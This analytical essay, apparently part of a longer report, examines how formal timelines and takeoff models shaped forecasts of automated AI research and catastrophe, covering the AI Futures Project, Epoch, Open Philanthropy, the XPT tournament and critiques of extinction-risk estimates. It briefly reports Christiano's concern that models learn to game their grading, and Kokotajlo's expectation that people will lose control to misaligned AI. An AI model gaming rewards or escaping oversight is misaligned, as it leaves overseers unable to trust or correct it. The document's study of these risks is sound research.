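A few groups, including the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI, Forethought and staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), say that formal models inform their forecasts. They adjust or qualify the models' results, and any view they hold about catastrophe depends on arguments beyond the models. Sharing a model has helped some of them identify exactly what they disagree about. But the largest recent changes of mind came after new measurements, and people who use no model changed their minds at about the same time.

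### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project publishes its authors' personal forecasts beside the model's output, so readers can see how much judgement changes the result. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the authors, ran the model with his own inputs and then adjusted what it gave him:

| | Model's output | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for full automation of coding | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
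| Date with a 90% chance of full automation | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of going from there to superintelligence in under a year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of doing so in under three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland chose later dates than the model's mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with the group's earlier model, which put a superhuman coder in December 2028 when his own median was 2030. By the end of 2025, he thought 2030 looked closer to right. He forecast a faster takeoff than the model's because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

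Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, had a strong feeling that full automation of coding was less than five years away, but he moved his forecast towards the model's later date, explaining that his intuitions were probably wrong. He kept the model's median, widened the range at both ends, and drew his forecast of takeoff speed by eye.

The group also uses judgement to choose inputs, some of which it calls "intuitive guesses". In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four reasons for expecting automated coding sooner. Three concerned METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and the fourth was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He had assumed that AI could replace a company's programmers once it could complete, 80% of the time, tasks that would take a human three years. He cut this to one year. If task length doubles every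 four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In total, his median moved about a year and a half earlier.

Even close colleagues using one model can end up far apart. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for full automation of coding:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
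| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians span just over two years, but the dates in the last column span 40. All three thought automation might come very soon, and they disagreed far more about how long it could take if it didn't.

Three months later the group's forecasts moved sharply. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

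The group responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland must have made his forecast more than two years earlier, because an AI that replaces every researcher also has to automate coding, which he had expected in 2030.

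METR's report caused more of this change than the model did, and the authors call it their biggest single source of evidence. After filtering, the forecast also relies on a small and unusual set of simulations, which may match the present for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for the error that had made their model too slow but reached no firm conclusion.

### From a policy to a number of days

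In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project added the delay to its model and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that figure is slightly too low.

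The two descriptions are compatible. Six weeks is a lot for a company to give up in a close race, but Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model for its own AI research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model themselves to estimate the effect on superintelligence. The estimates from both analyses are:

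| | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to AI that replaces all AI researchers (Lifland) | 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Without a formal model, few people would guess that a 60-day wait might cause an overall delay of four months, or that delaying one training run by six weeks might cause an overall delay of three days.

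The takeoff model estimates how much time a policy would add, but the risk depends on how much time safety research needs, which the model does not estimate. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and Lifland reads Amodei's essay as implying that the right choices could make the danger very small without much international coordination. Lifland thinks making the danger that small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China, because nobody is close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

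### Epoch AI, Forethought and Open Philanthropy

Epoch AI publishes models without adopting their outputs as its own forecasts. With its median inputs, Epoch's GATE model gives 2034 for AI that can do almost everything, according to the AI Futures Project. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, expected a far longer wait. He compared views with a colleague, Matthew Barnett, in a recorded conversation, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. *Summary of Epoch’s AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil expected AI to transform economic growth in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected it in 10 to 15. They differed mainly over whether AI that acts well on its own is much harder to build than AI with specialised skills. GATE represents that question only as one number, the amount of computing power needed for full automation, so each of them could have used the model to support his own date.

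Forethought's researchers start with historical estimates of the returns to research, r, and use their judgement to raise or lower them for things the data miss before calculating anything. The AI Futures Project considers these adjustments ad hoc. It also objects to expressing every improvement in AI as an increase in the number of workers, and prefers to measure how good AI is at choosing research directions. Tom Davidson, who moved to Forethought from Open Philanthropy, has since made a toy model in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software explosion occurs. Because the forecast is conditional, it doesn't help anyone judge how likely or how dangerous the explosion is.

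With his own inputs, Davidson's earlier compute-centric model at Open Philanthropy gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and that updating those inputs, without changing his equations, moves the date about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Open Philanthropy's staff also came closest to connecting such a date with a probability of catastrophe. One of them, Joseph Carlsmith, estimated that probability at 5% in six steps, but a timelines model could inform only the first step.

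### Forecasts without a model

Some of the most widely discussed estimates of late 2026 put a probability on catastrophe without using a growth or takeoff model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports two estimates by Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

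Christiano supported the one-in-three figure with a concrete scenario in which harm comes from how AI behaves. Forbes Australia reported from the lectures that he worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter. Hubinger gave this as a personal estimate and judged that current models pose little risk.

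In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, which he took as a preview of what would happen in AI research. This argument by analogy depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer.

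In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI was less productive than people assumed because it lacked some learning abilities. He had therefore not always expected a takeoff.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI news, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Both updated largely in response to the same METR report, although Mowshowitz thinks people should have believed the AI companies' own statements months earlier. The AI Futures Project's detailed simulation and Mowshowitz's informed judgement gave fairly similar answers, so the simulation can't have been necessary for reaching them.

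### Clancy and Besiroglu on explosive growth

In 2023 the magazine *Asterisk* published a debate about explosive growth between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author on *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Both reasoned from growth theory. Besiroglu argued that AI able to replace workers would create a feedback loop between output and new ideas. Clancy accepted the logic for an economy in which AI does everything, but he expected some work, such as physical experiments and getting approval from regulators, to stay slow and hold back the rest. At the end of the debate they still disagreed about how much of the economy's work AI would take over, and how quickly.

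The earlier bottleneck calculations narrow this dispute a little. They imply that if a tenth of all tasks are hard to automate, this rules out explosive growth only if the other nine tenths are also automated slowly, so the speed of automation matters more than the share of tasks that are hard to automate.

But the calculations can't determine that speed. Economists have data on how long electricity and computers took to spread, but none on a technology that can do most of the work of installing itself. The sceptics and the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project couldn't resolve their disagreement over much the same point.

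### titotal and the *AI 2027* model

The dispute over *AI 2027* went much further into a model's details. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind the scenario, after Lifland had checked a draft of the critique for errors. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) notes that Lifland had by then released an updated model that met some of the objections, but thinks most still applied.

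The main target was the assumption that AI's progress on long tasks would be "superexponential", meaning that each doubling of task length would take less time than the last. The AI Futures Project argues on theoretical grounds that if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, the measured length must rise towards infinity within a finite time, which it can't do by doubling at a steady rate. The argument doesn't show when the doublings will start to speed up.

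Recent data can't show that very well either. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If every doubling takes six months, ten of them take five years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take about three years and three months, and infinitely many take five years. But the first three doublings take 18 months if the doubling time is constant and just over 16 if it shrinks. That difference is easy to miss in noisy measurements, even though the two curves later diverge widely.

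With its middle inputs, the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if progress was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. Other people could test this assumption themselves. *The practical value of flawed models* broadly agrees with titotal, and its author had already run the simulation with the chance of superexponential growth set to roughly zero.

The two sides also disagreed about how good a model has to be before anyone uses it, and no parameter in the AI 2027 model represents that disagreement. titotal wanted a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to existing data, and objected to people basing life decisions on toy models. Lifland replied that the model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see and criticise the reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, concluded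 that many of the disagreements came down to how closely a model's calculations should match past data. He thought titotal had sometimes demanded too much.

Lifland did move. His median for AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In December the AI Futures Project replaced the model, which put a superhuman coder about five years later than the superexponential version of the old one. The authors could break down the difference:

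| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about task length | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The first row includes two mistakes in the old model. It assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. Critics and authors could hardly have found errors like these in a forecast made by intuition.

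Nobody changed position on the central dispute. The December model still assumed superexponential progress in its middle case. Kokotajlo calculated that steady exponential progress would delay automated coding by about five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if the fast pace of recent doublings continued.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues noted that people strongly disagreed about this assumption and that it could lead to vastly different predictions, so they added two methods that depend on it less. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the disputed curve less important, though its shape remained unsettled.

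### Erdil and Kokotajlo on a software explosion

In late November 2026, Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, for a planned debate, but found that they agreed on much more than he had expected (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

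Erdil attributed the gap to the "software-only singularity", another name for a software intelligence explosion, such as ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence. Kokotajlo expected AI research to be fully automated, most likely in 2027, and thought progress would then probably accelerate greatly.

In terms of the equation that takeoff models share, they disagreed about whether r stays above 1 without extra chips and how much further software can improve. Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace. In the earlier worked example, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, AI reaches that pace after about nine doublings, when software is about 400 times as efficient as at the start. With λ at 0.6, it would take 43 doublings, and software would have to become around ten trillion times as efficient, which is very unlikely to be possible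 on the same chips. So someone who thinks r is slightly above 1 could still reasonably share Erdil's doubts.

Erdil's position also shows that a person can accept one kind of model without accepting the other. He and Besiroglu gave explosive growth roughly even odds if AI can broadly replace workers, but a software explosion needs much faster returns from research alone.

Neither man seems to have changed his view much during the conversation. Erdil began by giving a range of 10% to 20%, and Patel's summary puts him at around 20%. Erdil's views have changed a lot over a longer period, though. When he and Besiroglu appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast while launching a company to automate work, the first topic was why general AI would take another three decades. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, which is probably at least ten years earlier, though the definitions may not match exactly.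 The change is more likely due to rapid progress in AI than to any argument about equations.

Patel says another important crux is how well AI systems would treat people once the systems greatly outnumber and outthink them. The discussion was partly about how much it matters that today's systems are mostly nice. Kokotajlo expects people will probably lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slow down substantially. Erdil could accept all of Kokotajlo's dates and still reject that conclusion.

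### Do shared models help people agree?

The best argument that formal models narrow their users' disagreements is that they turn a vague disagreement into a difference over a measurable quantity. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said similarly that a concrete scenario gives people a starting point for saying what they think would or wouldn't happen. A model does this with numbers. In November 2026 METR estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic, a quantity that the AI Futures Project had forecast, and the project's forecasters could see at once that they had been wrong. Their forecasts then became earlier and more alike, with all of them settling on 2027 as the likely year for fully automated AI research.

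The opposing argument is that a model often moves the disagreement to an input that is just as hard to settle. The speed-up from AI coding tools is a good test, because Lifland and colleagues chose it as their preferred measure. In their simple version, coding is fully automated when AI makes programmers 20 times as fast, and the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speed-up in August 2026 means a gain of 1, which has to grow to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The same calculation with other published figures gives:

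| Speed-up in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Date of automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic staff in April | September 2027 |

METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo also lengthened the doubling time from about three and a half months to five, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and another researcher. That change brought the forecasts closer together through deference rather than measurement.

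The dispute over the speed-up is still easier to make progress on than the one over superexponential growth, because researchers can run better studies of programmers. The dates in the table are less than three years apart, and each new study should narrow the range. Clancy and Besiroglu had no comparable studies, because nobody can observe how fast an economy automates its last tasks until it is doing so.

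The pace of AI progress lies somewhere in between. METR's central estimate was that the pace had doubled at Anthropic, but it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and its figure for AI's share of the acceleration was a guess. But according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Anthropic hasn't released equally detailed data, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

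Some inputs may also become harder to measure just as they start to matter most. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo worried that METR might have to stop tracking task length by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. He also thought that, for the time being, disagreements about how to model a takeoff mattered more than evidence about any parameter.

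In these three disputes, models helped most when the participants already accepted the same framework and new data arrived within months. They helped participants find errors in arithmetic and logic and see which assumptions were worth arguing about. They did little for people who disagreed, as titotal and Lifland did, about whether to trust such a framework at all.

Models also did little to narrow disagreement about the risk of catastrophe, because that risk depends partly on how governments and companies react. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that extending trend lines has worked well for AI capabilities but that many such methods fail or mislead when forecasters apply them to politics. Amodei and Lifland could agree on every number in the table of waiting periods and still disagree about whether a few months would improve safety.

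## Would relying on models make forecasts more accurate?

Over two or three years, simple formulas have predicted at least as well as individual forecasters. Growth and takeoff models have a much shorter, mixed record. The best-documented takeoff forecasts seem to have overestimated the pace of progress for 2025 and underestimated it for 2026. Nobody has yet shown that predicting AI progress accurately, with or without a model, makes a person's estimate of catastrophic risk more reliable.

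### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants badly underestimated AI. They had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
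| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030.

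The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four questions. Rapid progress in language models explains all four results, so together they are little more evidence than a single result, which would be two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65. The questions also covered only what AI can do, and someone who correctly predicts that an AI will win an Olympiad medal can still be wrong about whether AI will kill people.

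The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected faster technological change in general, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

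The researchers also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the participants' accuracy gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI or the AI experts' estimate of 3%.

### Formulas against judgement

The researchers compared the participants' forecasts with those of two formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either formula. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

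This fits a long line of research in psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. Later reviews broadly agreed. Unlike a person, who may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

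The finding transfers only partly to AI risk. Researchers could fit Meehl's kind of formula to many past cases with known outcomes, such as whether patients recovered. There are no past takeoffs to fit a takeoff model to, so its builder has to choose some of the most important inputs by judgement. The choice is therefore between a person's direct estimate and an untested formula that contains several of that person's estimates, whereas Meehl compared people with tested formulas.

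The XPT formulas also did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI questions, a formula that assumed no change would have missed all four results in the table. A trend line could have done better, but it isn't a takeoff model, and it would fail once AI began to speed up its own development.

Evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question was open for 214 days in a project by the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. that compared superforecasters with other participants in an online competition. They also cite a 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues of slow-moving variables in world politics. It found that, on at least some types of question, experts' judgement beat simple extrapolation from base rates even 25 years ahead, though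 the experts were much less accurate at that range than over two years or less. But the study covered kinds of event that had happened before, while a forecast of extinction by 2100 has no earlier cases to draw on and looks three times as far ahead.

### The cruxes from 2023

The sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 project forecast the answers to 36 questions that resolve by 2030. Most are about whether something will happen by then, so they could already have resolved as "yes" but usually can't resolve as "no" for another three years. Scoring only the questions that have already resolved would make anyone who tends to give high probabilities look more accurate than they are.

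At least one question now appears to have an answer. It asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. An AI system would count as responsible if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that someone had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. In November 2026, work with AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. The answer should therefore be "yes", though the panel would have to confirm it.

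The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%, so the people less worried about AI made the better forecast. By their own conditional forecasts, however, neither group should change its risk estimate much:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk of catastrophe if AI solves such a problem | 20% | 0.12% |
| Median risk if it doesn't | 23.75% | 0.10% |
| Value of information, as a share of the maximum | 0.29% | 0% |

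Participants spent about ten minutes on these answers, and real events may change people's views more than they expect. Dwarkesh Patel, for example, brought forward his date for superintelligence largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. But people can expect AI sooner without thinking it will be riskier once it arrives, and the conditional forecasts suggest that neither group saw mathematical ability as a sign of danger.

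The question of whether AI could reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs may also be close to a "yes", depending on how strictly a judge reads "reliably". The sceptics put the chance of a "yes" at 70% and the concerned group put it at 65%. A "yes" would leave the concerned group's median estimate at 25% and the sceptics' at 0.12%.

The question that mattered most to the concerned group before 2030 is still open. It is whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will have halved their estimates of existential risk. If they have, the group's median risk falls to 6%, and if not, it rises to about 32%. One of the five, Paul Christiano, now sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. For that to be half his earlier estimate, the earlier one must have been 100%, although the two may not cover quite the same outcome.

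### How the takeoff forecasts did

Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's compute-centric model are hard to score because their main outputs are dates, most of which are still in the future. Karnofsky summarized Cotra's model as giving a little over a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which implies only a small chance by 2026. The absence of transformative AI so far is therefore almost no evidence for or against the model.

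*AI 2027* made many more predictions that people can check. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's authors found that progress on their quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
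| Date the leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The software score started at 72%, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of 13. The 65% comes from averaging whole categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but the authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

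People without a shared model made a similar mistake about software. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the AI Digest's survey of expectations for 2025. Respondents predicted a top score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual best was 81%. They also expected about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned, a much larger error than the one in *AI 2027*.

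Most of the scenario's predictions weren't outputs of the timelines model behind it, which forecast when AI would automate coding. A better test of the model is the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. By the end of 2025, this length had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so the model did well on this measure. But it had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, because the authors had drawn the graph wrongly, and readers who relied on the graph were misled.

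*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a takeoff during 2027. Its authors then used the slower pace to correct their forecast. At 65% of the forecast pace, the 21 months before the takeoff become about 32, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By November 2026 this correction looked like a mistake. Because of METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, the authors now thought that an AI able to replace all of a company's researchers would probably arrive in 2027, close to the original scenario. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors expected. Its forecast looked wise at the end of 2025 but much less so a year later. A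 ranking of these forecasters would have changed within months, and it could change again.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's personal forecasts offer a rare comparison between a model and the judgement of people who used it. Lifland twice chose a date one to two years later than his model gave. If AI automates coding in 2027, the model was closer both times. Kokotajlo had expected automation sooner than the date the December 2025 model gave, and he moved towards that later date. In that case, deferring to the model would have made his forecast worse. Two people and an event that hasn't happened yet are very thin evidence, but trusting the model clearly wouldn't have helped both of them.

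### Wrong inputs or wrong equations?

One way to diagnose a bad forecast is to rerun the model with the correct inputs. If the forecast becomes accurate, the original inputs caused the error. If it doesn't, there is probably a mistake in the equations or in the code that implements them.

The inputs seem to have been the main problem with Davidson's forecast, because updating them without changing the equations moved his date for human-level AI about ten years earlier.

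*AI 2027* also had a bad input, which better equations could not have corrected. It set the early-2025 speed-up from AI coding tools too high because, as the AI Futures Project explains, METR hadn't yet published its study of how those tools affected programmers. By the end of 2025, the project's estimate of the speed-up was about what *AI 2027* had assumed for the start of the year.

Cotra's model has uncertain inputs, and its structure cannot represent AI doing AI research, whatever inputs are chosen. That omission mattered little in 2020, but it matters more now that AI does a growing share of the research.

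Correcting a model's equations doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project corrected two mistakes in its *AI 2027* model, and both corrections moved the predicted date of full automation later. If full automation does arrive in 2027, the uncorrected model will have been more accurate, probably because its errors happened to offset something else it left out.

Trying a range of inputs protects a forecaster only against errors in those inputs. If every simulation uses the same wrong equation, running 200,000 of them gives a precise but wrong answer.

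### Are estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to use?

The records above cover test scores, prices and dates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that nobody can justify a probability of extinction well enough for governments to act on it. They don't object to such forecasts as research.

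There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI, so a forecaster can't use them to persuade a sceptic, as a car insurer could. For asteroids, theory helps because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory covers how AI will develop and how governments will respond. The sceptic therefore has only the forecaster's judgement to go on, and might trust it if the forecaster had a good record.

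Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's track record doesn't reveal whether they estimate very small probabilities accurately. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Their forecasts differ for only about one event in a hundred, so their average scores barely differ. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take roughly 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion with the Brier score, which squares each error. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record.

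They also think the published figures are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. And under a logarithmic scoring rule, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster may lean upwards. They find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. The XPT's results on AI progress are a reason to take underestimation more seriously, since both groups gave low probabilities to the progress that occurred.

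In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. This is a strong objection to their policy advice, but not to their doubts about risk estimates.

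The podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (Doom Debates, 2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. For a Bayesian, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, so it doesn't have to be based on a set of past cases. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object to a state limiting people's freedom because of a number it can't explain to them.

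The Bayesian reply is stronger against their alternative, which is to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Such policies may be enough if the risk is one in a million, but perhaps not if it's 10%. A government that adopts only these policies has therefore made a judgement about the size of the risk, even if it doesn't state a number.

Another commenter pointed out that people who give a probability of doom usually don't state how they assume people will respond to the danger. Scientists can estimate the risk an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. Forecasters can meet this objection only by stating the response they assume, for example by giving one forecast for a world with a 60-day waiting period and another for a world without it.

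### Does the objection apply equally to models?

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of forecasts applies less to what takeoff models forecast than to the risk of catastrophe. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, such as the length of tasks AI can complete and the growth of GDP, because people can score them within a few years. But they warn that a precise question may miss what matters. For example, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040, although the question defined this by performance in graduate exams.

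The objection also applies to models that forecast catastrophe itself. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts that use the brain's computing power to estimate how much computing power AI needs, because the assumptions are far shakier than those about asteroids and have no bearing on whether people would lose control. They add that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. A careful user has to allow for that chance, so the final figure is partly a guess even if every earlier step was calculated.

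They also make one of the few direct statements about model use. After reading the XPT's rationales, they conclude that the forecasters "aren't using quantitative models", especially when judging how likely a bad outcome is once powerful AI exists. By their account, the existing estimates are nearly all judgement, and growth or takeoff models didn't cause the poor justification they criticise.

A formula for the whole risk can be just as fragile. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, treating the probabilities as uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

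The result can depend heavily on how such uncertain figures are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The ordinary average of the two figures is about 20%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 2%. This tenfold gap comes from the choice of average, not from any information about AI. A geometric mean can be a sensible compromise between two people's opinions, and Rosenberg and colleagues use one for odds. But a person who considers both possibilities equally likely, and can't find out which is true, faces a risk of about 20%.

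Models do make forecasts easier to explain. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish the process and evidence behind a number, and a model with open code shows both better than a paragraph of reasons. titotal could find faults in the *AI 2027* model because it was public. An official could use such a model to explain a forecast of AI progress to the public, but would still need a separate argument for the probability that this progress leads to disaster.

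*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes new forecasting tournaments that hold people rigorously accountable for short-term accuracy. The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will take over AI research in 2027, the scores for these questions will arrive about three years later.
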